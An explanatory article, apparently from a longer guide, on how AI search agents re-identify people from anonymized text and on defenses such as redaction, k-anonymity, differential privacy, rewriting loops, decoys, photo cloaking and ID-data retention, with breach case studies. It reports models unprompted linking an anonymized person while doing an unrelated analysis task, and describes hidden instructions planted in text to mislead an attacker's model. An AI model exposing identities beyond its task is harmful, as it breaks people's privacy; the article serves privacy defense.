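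*A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) repeats the low estimate for well-anonymized Swiss cases, but relies on this same experiment. The estimate does not measure what current agents can do. However, the court's result shows that careful editing by trained staff removes much of what a model without outside sources could use.

Wen and Li's results fit that reading. When a person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified that person 91% of the time. But even with the best setup, the searches returned the name for only 53% of interviews. The hard part is usually finding the right page, so people with little about them online are better protected than people with long public records.

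Ko and colleagues found other limits when they reran older attacks with newer tools. Given two ratings with errors added, a GPT-5 agent found the right record in pools of 1,000 Netflix subscribers 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the older Netflix method at its usual setting. Claude 4.5 found it only 53.3% of the time, and its results varied widely between samples. With eight ratings, all the methods were above 97%, so the older method still works very well on data that suits it.

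They also tested an agent on search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. It identified ten people from 40 histories, but the researchers had picked those 40 from about 1.6 million because they repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. In a test closer to Hanna's situation, an agent read 30 ChatGPT conversations with names and addresses masked. It named one person, correctly, but could only narrow most of the conversations down to a broad group. The researchers could confirm the answer because the logs came from at most 12 possible users.

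Models can also link records without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one of them anonymized, with exactly one person in both. They asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases and GPT-5 in no more than 25%. An instruction to protect privacy cut the rates to 7% and zero, but the models completed the task slightly less often. An analyst who uses a model to combine a staff survey with a personnel file could therefore learn who wrote what without meaning to.

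### Running the test

A platform or a data publisher can run a similar test before it releases anything.

1. Describe the attacker. State what he starts with, what he can search, and how many candidates he has to choose from.
2. Build pairs with known answers, from volunteers who agree to take part or from accounts split in two. Include people who write little and people who try to hide.
3. Add people who have no match. Zero wrong names among *n* such people rules out only error rates above about 3/*n*, so a few hundred aren't enough to test an attack meant for millions.
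4. Record TPR, FMR and FPIR at several confidence thresholds, and calculate precision for every plausible value of *p*.
5. Keep the agent's searches as well as its answers. When Wen and Li told models to protect privacy, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named nobody, but it had still found the person's name in 62% of the interviews.
6. Repeat the test when stronger models appear, and before each new release.

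The rule in the third step also applies to recall. If a publisher tests 100 of 1,250 interviews and the agent identifies nobody, as many as 3% of the interviewees, or about 37 people, could still be identifiable. A publisher can't take back text that others have copied, so before publishing it should consider what next year's models might be able to do. Li notes that the risk to the scientists will also grow as they publish more papers.

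Hanna can do a rougher version herself with an open model running on her own computer. She should ask it to list every fact that quietheron's posts reveal, then check whether each one appears under her own name in places such as a staff page, a professional register or an old newspaper notice. She should not paste the posts into the Robin Vale account and ask who wrote them, because that would give the chatbot company the link she is trying to hide.

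She will learn more from the list than from asking a model to name her. A model that fails to name her may have declined or lacked a search tool, and another run might succeed. If the list contains her town, job and birthday, a stranger needs little else to identify her. She can stop posting such details, and she can delete or rewrite the posts that reveal the most, starting with the birthday.

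## Hiding identity in text, images and behavior

Hanna may not want to delete every revealing post, because other people with epilepsy find them useful. She could instead change what the posts reveal. A hospital that shares patient records has the same choice, and so does anyone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter full of names. Different techniques alter words, columns of data, writing style, visible behavior or photographs.

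### Removing names and numbers

Redaction software uses fixed patterns to find phone numbers, card numbers and email addresses, and a small language model to label the words that name people, places and organizations. It then deletes each item or replaces it with a tag such as [PERSON]. Microsoft's free tool Presidio works this way.

Redaction barely affects a text's usefulness, but it gives the writer little protection. Wen and Li ran the redaction tool Presidio on 143 of their artificial interviews, each of which at least one attacking model had already traced to the right person. The tool changed 0.42% of the characters. The average success rate of 12 attackers fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one attacker still succeeded on 85% of the interviews.

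Ordinary phrases can identify people too. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a comment by someone who walked over after final exams to see the "left shark" live. The left shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there. Software that removes place names would miss this clue because the comment doesn't name a place.

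In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often people can still be identified from redacted text. They drew 100 profiles from US census data and had GPT-4.1 write texts that mentioned some of each person's details. They then ran the texts through redaction tools and had the same model guess what was missing. They counted a person as identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or if the remaining details gave it more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person from the US population.

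| Tool | Details in standard form | Details in unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt by Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of all tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Azure did well partly because it also deleted harmless words. On a smaller set of profiles, Presidio left 48% of people identifiable in English and 88% in Spanish, so a buyer should test a tool in the language of the data.

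In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested how much else an attacker could learn about a patient from a set of redacted medical case descriptions. The attacker used three reworded facts about the patient to find the matching record, then read the rest of it. After Azure's tool had removed the identifiers, 74% of the information could still be inferred, compared with 85% for the unredacted records, so redaction had removed only about an eighth of what the attacker could learn.

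Redaction works better when it targets the passages attackers use. Wen and Li trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to mark those passages. Deleting them changed 2.64% of the characters and cut the attackers' average success to 35%. But *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no list of forbidden words can be complete, because whether a phrase is private depends on its context. It concludes that redaction can reduce the risk by an unknown amount but can't guarantee privacy.

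### Making records match

Data in a table are easier to protect because the columns are known. Latanya Sweeney proposed a standard, k-anonymity, in 2002. A table meets it if each record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least *k* − 1 others. To meet it, the publisher makes details coarser, for example by replacing a town with a district, and drops any row that still stands out.

Suppose the epilepsy forum surveys five members and wants to publish the answers without names.

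| Member | Town | Age | Seizure this year | Published district | Published age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna | Alder | 41 | Yes | North | 40–49 |
| Second | Birch | 44 | Yes | North | 40–49 |
| Third | Cedar | 23 | No | South | 20–29 |
| Fourth | Dunmore | 27 | Yes | South | 20–29 |
| Fifth | Dunmore | 29 | No | South | 20–29 |

The forum publishes only the last three columns. The smallest group has two members, so *k* is 2. A colleague who knows Hanna's age and town can't tell which of the two northern rows is hers, but both contain "Yes", so the colleague still learns about her seizure. A publisher also has to check that the sensitive answers vary within each group.

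Merging all five rows into "whole county, 20–49" would raise *k* to 5 and fix that problem, but it would also hide the apparent link between age and seizures, which the forum may have run the survey to find. Krčo and colleagues report that the UK's standard for health data is *k* = 5.

Coarser details can protect people very well when a dataset has few columns, as Golle's figures showed for birth years instead of full birth dates. With thousands of columns, as in the Netflix ratings, a publisher would have to coarsen nearly everything, and free text has no fixed columns to coarsen.

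### Adding noise to totals

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change what a publisher releases. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's record, and for any set of results *S*:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Every possible result must be almost as likely without Hanna's record as with it. The number ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be, and a smaller ε gives more privacy.

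Suppose the forum wants to publish how many members in Hanna's county had a seizure this month, and the true number is 12. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the forum can meet the definition by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε. The noise is drawn from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. With ε = 1, the forum might publish 12.4.

An attacker who knows about everyone except Hanna knows that the true count is 11 or 12. A published count of 12.4 is e^(1.4 − 0.4), or about 2.7, times as likely with a true count of 12 as with 11. If he thought there was a 50% chance that Hanna had a seizure, he now puts the chance at 73%, and no published count could have made him more than 73% sure either way.

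| ε | Greatest ratio, e^ε | A 50% suspicion can rise to | Average error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 0.1 |

An average error of 10 makes a county's count of 12 useless but hardly affects a national count of 12,000, so the method suits large groups. The values of ε also add up across releases, so a forum that publishes a new count each month at ε = 0.1 reaches a total of 1.2 by the end of the year. But unlike the other techniques here, the method sets a limit that holds whatever the attacker already knows and however good future models are.

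Differential privacy works much less well on text. Xin and colleagues trained a model on the medical records with this protection and had it write artificial ones. Even at ε = 1024, where the formal guarantee is meaningless in practice, the inferable share fell to 10%, compared with 48% for artificial records made without the protection. But a model that used the protected records to answer medical questions got 42% right, compared with 69% using the originals and 44% using no record.

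### Rewriting until another model fails

Staab and colleagues used one language model to find clues and another to remove them.

1. The first model reads the text as an attacker would and lists what it can infer about the writer, such as age, sex or location, with its reasons.
2. The second model rewrites the passages that gave those clues, usually in more general terms. "I turn 42 on Halloween" might become "my birthday is in the fall".
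3. The first model attacks the new version. The loop stops when it can infer nothing more or after a set number of rounds.

In tests on 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 correctly inferred 87% of the personal attributes from the original comments, 66% after Azure's redaction, and 45% after three rounds of rewriting. After the rewriting, it still named the country in 46% of the cases where that was the fact to hide, but the city in only 1.3%. Fifty volunteers judged 93% of the rewritten texts usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the redacted ones. GPT-4 is now an old model, and it had no search engine in these tests.

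The loop works best when it has an exact list of what to hide. When Krčo and colleagues gave it the precise list of details in their texts, 2% of people remained identifiable from details in standard form, compared with 56% when it used Presidio's general list.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) uses a search agent to help decide which details to hide. The agent tries to identify the person and reports which details would help. The paper's system, AURA, uses this process to mark risky passages, drafts several replacements for those passages only, and keeps the draft that reveals least. Li, Wen and Li tested it on 53 of Anthropic's published interviews that an agent had previously traced to a likely person. Three models with web search then tried to identify the people from the rewritten interviews.

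| Method | People identified, of 53 | Research content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, short instruction | 11–18 | 87% |
| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 23–33 | 97% |
| Staab's loop | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA with the agent's list | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Word-by-word differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Word-by-word differential privacy, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59% |

The ranges cover the three attackers and, for AURA, also three versions of the system. The detailed instruction did worse than the short one, probably because it also specified what to preserve, and much of that was identifying. AURA gives the best balance in the table, but with only 53 interviews, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%.

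Anyone who sends a confidential text to an outside company's model to be anonymized has already disclosed it. AURA did as well with open models as with GPT-4.1, and a hospital could run the open models on its own machines. *GRASP* (2026) describes training one small model to attack the text, rewrite it and judge the result, so that the whole process can run locally.

### Changing writing style

People also reveal their identity by how they write, such as by their punctuation or favorite phrases. The usual remedy is to have a model rewrite everything in one neutral style. A forum regular who does this loses her recognizable voice, and her friends there may notice.

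Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested this on chatbot users. They imagined customers who had used a chatbot under their own accounts and then switched to a service that forwards questions anonymously. The company compares the new conversations with the old ones, which it still has. They set the attack to wrongly match 10% of people who had never been customers. At that setting, it correctly linked at least one new conversation for 50% to 75% of programmers using coding agents, a group of only about 30 people, and for up to 10% of general chatbot users.

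Rewriting every message in a formal style made almost no difference, and neither did a tool that removed names, emoji, odd capitalization and catchphrases. The attack compared embeddings, which capture what people write about as well as how they write, and changing the style doesn't change the subject. The measure is also strict, because the attack succeeds if it links even one conversation. If a defense independently hid each conversation 90% of the time, someone with 27 conversations would have all of them hidden only 6% of the time.

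As in the tracing tests, the number of wrong names depends on how many people have a match. At the rates for general users, wrong names would outnumber correct ones if most users of the anonymous service had never been customers.

The researchers also tried adding a hidden instruction to each conversation to make the attacker's software misread its subject. This made it harder to group one person's conversations, but not to link people to their old accounts. A company that looked for such instructions could also remove them.

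### Decoys and false details

In their 2015 book *Obfuscation*, Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum describe people who defend themselves by adding misleading information instead of withholding the truth. One example is the foil strips that bombers dropped in the Second World War to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. Nissenbaum and Daniel Howe had already applied the idea to web searches with TrackMeNot, a browser extension released in 2006. It sends random queries to search engines in the background, so the log mixes them with the user's real searches.

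Decoy searches do little harm to the user beyond taking some bandwidth and making her search suggestions less accurate. But they have to look like her real searches. If Hanna makes five searches about epilepsy among 200 random ones taken from news headlines, the epilepsy searches still stand out as the only subject she returns to. In 2010 Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena showed that a search engine with a short history of a user's queries could pick out many of the real ones with standard software. A better program would also search regularly for other illnesses, such as migraine, asthma and diabetes. An observer would then have four illnesses to choose from, as long as the program kept this up for years.

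False details in text work the same way. When Wen and Li replaced identifying facts in their interviews with plausible false ones, attackers' average success rate fell from 75% to 34%, about the same drop as with the best-targeted redaction. In 44 of the 143 interviews, no attacker could identify the person. Some reasoning models detected the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and still named the right person.

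Consistently false clues are easy to undo once an attacker knows about them. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, reversed every clue to patients' sex in a set of medical texts, so that "wife" became "husband". The attacking model guessed wrong about most patients, and the reversed texts looked safer than redacted ones on a common type of privacy score. When the researchers told the model about the reversal, the probability it gave to the correct sex rose from 25% to 77% on average. A tool may therefore score well on privacy by misleading the attacker, even when the information is still in the text.

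### Altering photographs

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for photographs it has collected to find the closest match. Fawkes, a free tool from 2020, slightly changes the pixels of a photograph before the user posts it. People see the same face, but the numbers shift toward someone else's. If a company builds its system from such pictures, the system should no longer recognize the user in an ordinary photograph, such as one from a security camera.

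*Fawkes* (2020) reported complete success against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. *LowKey* (2021), which introduced a rival tool, objected that those tests used collections of only 50 images and that the changes to the images were often visible.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) identified a deeper problem in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. The user has to alter her picture before she posts it and can't change it once someone has copied it, while the company can choose its software years later. The researchers tested both tools on photographs of 530 celebrities.

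- Against an ordinary recognizer, the tools worked. It misidentified protected users 55% to 77% of the time, and unprotected ones 8% of the time.
- After the researchers trained the recognizer on examples of altered pictures, it made no more mistakes on protected users than on anyone else. Another model could detect altered pictures with 99.8% precision and recall, so using the tool can itself attract attention.
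- The original Fawkes failed against every recognizer except the one it was designed to fool. An updated version defeated several more, but not two newer ones. LowKey defeated all of them except a recognizer built from OpenAI's image model CLIP.
- Switching to the better version didn't repair old pictures. When half of a user's photographs had the original alteration and half had the update, even the recognizer that the update targeted was wrong only 6% of the time.

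One unaltered photograph could also greatly weaken the protection, and most people already have some online. The researchers add that such tools can leave careful people worse off by leading them to post pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

Cropping out the face or replacing it with an artificial one avoids the problem because better software then has no real face to match, but the picture no longer works as a portrait of the person.

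### Cleaning a prompt on the device

Suppose Hanna wants a chatbot to improve a letter to her divorce lawyer. Software on her laptop can remove the personal details first. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) describes the usual procedure.

1. A detector on the device finds names, addresses and numbers.
2. The software replaces each with a labeled placeholder, and uses the same one every time the same detail appears. Her husband is always [PERSON_1].
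3. The list that connects placeholders to real details stays in the device's memory.
4. The chatbot's answer comes back with the placeholders in it, and the software puts the real details back.

The detector has to run before anything leaves the device. *SurrogateShield* (2026) points out that cloud redaction services cause the exposure they are supposed to prevent, since they receive the original text. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a small model for this purpose that people can run on their own machines. A company that already knows whose record it is handling can also search the prompt for that person's exact name and replace it. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) recommends doing this just before the prompt is sent, so that the company's own logs contain only placeholders.

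A system can only hide the personal details it detects. If it detects each one 95% of the time, it has a 36% chance of catching all 20 in a letter. *P2Skill* (2026) reports that its own system missed a name in one prompt and left the last four digits of a payment card in another. An attacker can also guess a hidden detail from the words around it. In a test in *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (2026), an attacker recovered 35% of the details hidden by an earlier method and about 1% of those hidden by a new one.

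Answers get worse when the software removes details that affect them. Divorce law differs between states, so Hanna should keep her state and hide her town. Realistic false names read better than placeholders, but a small model may not invent them reliably. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) found that a small model copied the names from the three examples in its instructions, whatever text it received. Varying the examples fixed this. The software can also fail to restore the original details if the chatbot changes "[PERSON_1]" to "Person One". *PromptGraph* (2026) describes software that leaves a blank in such cases instead of guessing. This protects privacy, but the user must finish the letter by hand.

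None of this hides the account. If Hanna sends the cleaned letter as Robin Vale, the company can still link it to everything else Vale has asked, unless she also uses anonymous access tokens. A model that runs entirely on her laptop sends nothing out, but it will probably write a worse letter.

### Whether obfuscation is fair

Brunton and Nissenbaum defend obfuscation as a tool for people who can't refuse to be watched. A search engine has a lot of data about Hanna, but she knows little about the search engine and can't negotiate its terms. The two also take seriously the objections that obfuscation is often dishonest, that it can waste resources and spoil data others rely on, and that its users may benefit from a free service funded by other people's data.

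Removing one's own details raises few of these problems. Whether a falsehood is fair depends mostly on whom it harms. When Robin Vale gives a chatbot the wrong birthday, it harms hardly anyone. If Hanna gave false answers in the forum's seizure survey, she would mislead the people it was meant to help, so she should skip questions instead. A false birthday on the forum could lead a searcher to another pharmacist who was born that day, and as Wen and Li note, pointing an attacker at an unrelated person moves the harm without removing it. A vague answer protects Hanna almost as well without pointing to anyone else.

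AdNauseam, a later extension that Howe and Nissenbaum helped to create, is a harder case. It clicks on every advertisement it blocks, which ruins the advertising company's profile of the user, but small businesses may also have to pay for the fake clicks. Google removed it from the Chrome store in 2017. People who object to tracking by a large company can reasonably think the protest is worth it, but the small businesses have not agreed to take part.

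The same tools also hide people who do harm. A harasser can use a rewriting loop to return after a ban, and a company can hide what a regulator asked for among thousands of irrelevant documents. Staab and colleagues reply that such people already had other ways to hide, while ordinary users had none. This is mostly true of determined criminals but less true of casual abusers, who benefit when hiding becomes easy. A platform can ban an account for what it posts without knowing who wrote it, so abuse doesn't justify forbidding everyone else to hide.

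### Choosing a technique

How to hide identity depends on who might try to identify the person and whether anyone can take the data back. If someone can withdraw the data, the protection only has to withstand today's attackers. Once others can copy it, the protection must withstand all later attackers too, so the holder should leave out the identifying detail or use a method whose protection doesn't depend on how good the attacker is.

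| Who might look | If the holder can withdraw the data | If others can copy them for good |
|---|---|---|
| A casual reader | Redact names and numbers | Redact, and blur rare jobs, places and dates |
| Someone who knows the person | Blur the details and limit who has access | Leave the episode out |
| A stranger with a search agent | Rewrite in a loop, then attack the result with several models | Publish only totals with noise, at a small ε |
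| A face recognition company | Show the picture only to people who won't repost it | Keep the face out of the picture |
| A chatbot company | Use placeholders, and a separate account or anonymous access | Use a model on one's own computer |

Few things on the internet belong in the middle column. Archives may already hold quietheron's old posts, so editing them will hide the original text only from people who read the forum itself. In new posts, Hanna can still describe a seizure and what helped while leaving out her job, her town and the date.

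## Storing, sharing and deleting identity data

Hanna can rewrite quietheron's posts, but not the image of her passport that a verification vendor holds. The harm that image could cause depends on what the vendor and its clients keep, and for how long.

### A procedure for whoever holds the data

The same steps suit a chatbot company, a forum that checks ages and a vendor that works for both.

1. Keep the answer and discard the document. After an age check, the service needs only the account number, "over 18", the method and the date.
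2. Store identity records and conversations in separate systems, with different encryption keys and different staff.
3. Set a deletion clock that starts when the check ends and runs without anyone's help.
4. Give every exception, such as an appeal, a fraud review or a legal hold, its own storage and its own end date.
5. Limit each vendor to the data its task requires, and make it delete that data when the task or the contract ends.
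6. Test that the deletion happens.

A service that stores only the result of an age check, such as "over 18", has little identity data to protect. Services that vet customers for hacking or biology tools may have to keep names, and then they need a table that matches each name to an account. They should keep this table separate from ordinary account records, so that support staff can't find an account by legal name with their usual search tool. They should also require employees to give a reason for opening an entry, and log each access.

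Deletion jobs often clear the main database and miss the backups. A company can avoid this by encrypting each day's images with a separate key. When it destroys the key a week later, every encrypted copy of those images becomes unreadable, including those in forgotten backups. Images that a support agent has already downloaded or attached to an email remain readable.

To test deletion, an employee can send a specimen passport with an invented name through the normal check, wait until its data should have been deleted, and then search for the name in the database, the restored backups, the logs, the support system and the vendor's console. The service can also count the people whose images it holds. If it checks 2,000 people a day and deletes images after seven days, it should never hold images of more than about 14,000 people. If it holds images of 20,000, a deletion job has stopped, or somebody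 has switched on an exception and forgotten it.

### How many people a retention period exposes

A service that runs 2,000 checks a day and keeps the images for 7 days holds images of 14,000 people at a time. If it kept them for a year, it would hold images of 730,000. A thief who stays in the system can also copy each day's new images. With *c* checks a day, *R* days of retention and *D* days before anyone notices the thief, he can copy the images of *c* × (*R* + *D*) people.

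| Images kept for | People exposed at any moment | People exposed by a 151-day intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| No time at all | 0 | 302,000 |
| 7 days | 14,000 | 316,000 |
| 30 days | 60,000 | 362,000 |
| 1 year | 730,000 | 1,032,000 |
| 3 years | 2,190,000 | 2,492,000 |

The 151 days come from a breach at IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that scans licenses for shops, casinos and car rental firms. The company admitted that an intruder had access to part of its cloud storage from 4 April to 2 September 2026 (Krebs, 2026, *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*).

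Cutting retention from a year to a week would reduce the loss in such a case by about two thirds. Cutting it from a week to nothing would protect only another 14,000 people if the thief can copy images as they arrive. Once retention is down to a week, faster detection helps more. If the service found the thief after ten days, he would have 34,000 people's images instead of 316,000. A check that runs entirely on the user's phone would leave him nothing to copy, but it is easier to cheat, as the EU's age app showed.

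Data kept as exceptions to the deletion limit can outgrow the main store. If 3% of those 2,000 people appeal each day and the company keeps their documents for a year, the appeals folder holds 21,900 people's documents. If it deletes each document when it closes the appeal, and an appeal takes five days, the folder holds 300. A legal hold that covers every user is worse because it stops all deletion. After 90 days, a service with a seven-day limit would hold 194,000 people's images. A company that receives such an order should ask for one that covers only named accounts, and should review it regularly, because nobody else is likely to remember it.

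### Discord's appeals

In 2025, users of the messaging platform Discord could send its support staff a photo of their ID to appeal its decision about their age. In September, attackers got into the support system. According to TechRadar's *Discord reveals more on data breach*, they said they had 58 hours of access through the account of a support agent at an outsourcing company. They demanded $5 million, later $3.5 million, and Discord refused to pay.

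Discord announced the breach on 3 October. Five days later, it said the attackers may have seen the ID photos of about 70,000 users (*Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service*, 2025). They may also have taken names, email and IP addresses, messages to support staff and the last four digits of payment cards. They didn't get passwords or messages outside the support system.

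SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reported the attackers' claim to have 2,185,151 photos totaling 1.5 terabytes, or about 31 for each of the 70,000 affected users Discord acknowledged. The average of 0.7 megabytes is normal for a photograph, but it doesn't show that the photos were of IDs. People attach all sorts of pictures to support requests, and one appeal may include both sides of a license and a selfie. Discord called the figures incorrect and part of the extortion. The attackers gave security researchers proof that they had got in, but this doesn't establish how many photos they took. Each side had a reason to distort its number, so 70,000 is best read as the minimum that Discord has admitted.

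The companies also disagree about whose systems failed.

| Party | Its account |
|---|---|
| Discord | The attackers compromised 5CA, an outside support provider that used the ID photos to review age appeals |
| 5CA | Nobody hacked it, it handled no government IDs for Discord, and the cause may have been human error |
| Zendesk, the support software that press reports named | Its systems were not compromised, and its software had no flaw that caused the breach |
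| The attackers | They used a support agent's account |

Engadget's *The company Discord blamed for its recent breach says it wasn't hacked* quotes 5CA's denial, which SecurityWeek also reported. Most of these statements could be true together. Someone who obtained a support agent's login, perhaps through the agent's mistake, could sign in normally without breaking any company's software. But 5CA's statement that it handled no IDs contradicts Discord's, unless a different contractor reviewed the appeals. Discord told The Record that it had stopped working with the vendor.

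Whoever was at fault, one support login apparently opened a very large number of tickets. The attackers' 1.6 terabytes over 58 hours comes to about 28 gigabytes an hour, thousands of times what an agent reading tickets would need, so a cap on downloads per login would have stopped them early. Discord had also had a warning in May 2023, when it disclosed a breach of an outside support agent's ticket queue.

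### The files Persona left public

A source map is a file that turns a website's published code, which is compressed and hard to read, back into readable code. On 4 February 2026, an engineer at Persona put a test server online with source maps left on, using a web domain set up to prepare for US government work. On 16 February, three researchers published a post reporting that they had found 2,456 files of interface code, the part that runs in a visitor's browser. In *Post-incident review*, Persona's own account, Harris (2026) writes that the server was shut down 24 minutes after the company's security team heard about the post. Harris blames an unclear policy on test servers and the lack of any automatic scan for source maps.

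The code listed 269 possible checks, including comparing a selfie with photographs of politicians and people on watchlists, and searching news reports for links to terrorism or espionage. Because Discord had just tried Persona and OpenAI still used it, many people concluded that a teenager's selfie went through all 269 checks.

The code shows what the software could do, but gives much less evidence of which features anyone used. Persona told Malwarebytes that no client uses all 269 checks (*Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026). Clients choose from a menu, and all of them receive the same interface code. Persona says the domain held no customer data, and the researchers published code rather than personal records.

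One of them, who writes as Celeste, then exchanged emails with Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, and published them. In *the watchers, pt. 2*, Celeste (2026) had asked about a Persona server whose web address combined OpenAI's name with "watchlistdb". Public certificate records show the server had been running since November 2023, about 18 months before OpenAI told users about any identity checks. Song answered that the server compared names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions lists, stored nothing and contained no face-matching code. He also said businesses often screen customers this way before verifying them. So a ChatGPT user who never uploaded an ID may still have had her stated name compared with a sanctions list. Song added that more than 99% of matches across Persona's clients are false, and that 20 list entries cause over 40% of them.

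Celeste couldn't check these answers from outside. In June, Persona published the results of a code review it had commissioned from the security firm Trail of Bits, which spent three engineering weeks on it. Song (2026), in *An independent code review of Persona’s data practices*, reports that the reviewers found no evidence against his claims about the watchlist service, no face matching in it and no back door for police. The review listed addresses among the details the service compares, though Song's emails had not. The reviewers saw no client's data, so they could confirm what the code allows but not which features each client had switched on.

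### Whether Persona's retention periods conflict

Critics also pointed out that Persona and its clients seemed to give different answers about how long they keep people's documents.

| Source | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Persona's code, as Song describes the review | The longest period any client can choose | 3 years |
| OpenAI's policy, in Celeste's emails with Song | Identity checks | Up to 1 year |
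| OpenAI's help page | ChatGPT age checks | Within 7 days |
| Song's emails | Age checks generally | Deletion scheduled immediately |
| Discord's deleted help page | A Persona trial in the UK | Up to 7 days |
| Discord's public statement | ID documents | Immediately, in most cases |

Most of these retention periods are consistent. Three years is the maximum, OpenAI sets its own limit of one year within that, and age checks have a shorter limit. But "immediately" conflicts with "up to 7 days". *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) identifies this conflict in Discord's statements about a trial that lasted less than a month. Song told Gioino that Persona had deleted each person's data right after the check. The seven days may have been a safety margin, or "scheduled immediately" may mean that deletion is scheduled at once but happens a week later.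 At 2,000 checks a day, a seven-day delay would mean holding 14,000 people's documents at a time. A client can find out when data is deleted by submitting a specimen passport, but Hanna can't.

The review is also ambiguous about photographs. It found no evidence that Persona retains "biometric data, as defined by GDPR", the EU's data protection law. Under that law, a photograph of a face counts as biometric data only when software has processed it in a way that can identify the person, so the finding doesn't show that Persona deletes the selfie or the passport picture.

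### More vendor breaches in 2026

The IDScan breach was much larger than Discord's. On 31 August, Krebs learned of a criminal site called Nexus that was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driver's licenses. The total grew by nearly 400,000 in a day, so the thieves were apparently still copying scans. Krebs searched for more than a dozen friends and relatives, with their permission, and found scans for nine of them. All nine had traveled on or near the dates on their scans, and several had rented cars from Hertz. Many records included the infrared and ultraviolet images that scanners use to spot fakes, which a forger could use as a template.

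The size of this theft is as uncertain as that of the Discord theft. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, reported that the company's notice to Illinois estimated 13 to 15 million people, and Gonzales (2026), in *IDScan Breach Filing*, reported a filing that lists 13 million. IDScan didn't explain how it made its estimate. The company performs over 21 million checks a month, so five months of access would cover more than 100 million scans, including many repeat scans of the same people.

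Krebs's license scan dated from a car rental in June 2025. If the intruder arrived in April 2026, as IDScan says, the company had kept the scan for about ten months. If the thieves had been copying data for over a year, as they claimed, IDScan had failed to notice them for much longer than it admits. If IDScan had deleted scans after a week, an intruder who arrived in April would not have found this one.

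According to IDScan's documentation, new clients' accounts keep every record by default, and only plans more expensive than Basic allow shorter retention. Caesars Entertainment, which stopped using the service in February 2025, said it had never authorized IDScan to keep its data. Krebs also cites a survey by the Industry Group, a trade organization, which found that ten of 26 vendors of ID-checking equipment published nothing about how long they keep images. Illinois requires cannabis shops to scan every customer's ID and sets no deadline for deleting the scan. An organization choosing a vendor should therefore check the default retention settings first, and get written proof of deletion when it stops using the vendor.

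The public may also learn of a breach late. IDScan posted its notice on 4 September but instructed search engines not to list the page (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*). In November, members of Congress wrote to IDScan, Persona and three other firms, asking them to collect, store and share less data (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*).

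In June 2026, Schneier described in *One Million Passports Leaked Online* a leak of almost a million passports from a system that checked IDs for cannabis shops, and complained that a minor check had endangered a valuable document. An intruder got into the vendor Sumsub in July 2024 through a malicious attachment to a support ticket, and the company found out only in early 2026, according to *Sumsub, European KYC third party company, suffers a data leak*. Sumsub said that the intruder reached names, email addresses and phone numbers but no identity documents. Separate storage should limit breaches in this way. Another vendor, IDMerit, disputes a report that it left a billion records exposed, according to Biometric Update's *IDMerit disputes report of 1b records exposed in unsecured ID verification database*.

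Security Affairs' *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* cites a report that counted 88 incidents, 41 of which exposed documents, selfies, fingerprints or face templates. The 41 is the more useful number, because the full list includes incidents like the exposure of Persona's source maps, which revealed no customer records. In the opinion piece *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, Kolas (2026) expects age-check laws to create more stores of identity data just as AI makes attacks easier. Kolas concedes that nobody has tied the IDScan breach to online age checks, since the company mostly scans IDs in person.

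### Conversations under a verified name

Someone who steals Hanna's passport image learns who she is. An ID check can also link that identity to her chat history, which shows what she is worried about, so it matters more who else can see the chats.

Some employees and contractors of AI companies can read chats, for instance to investigate abuse or answer a support request. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when a user seems to be planning to hurt others, its systems send the chat to human reviewers, who may tell the police about an imminent threat. It said it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

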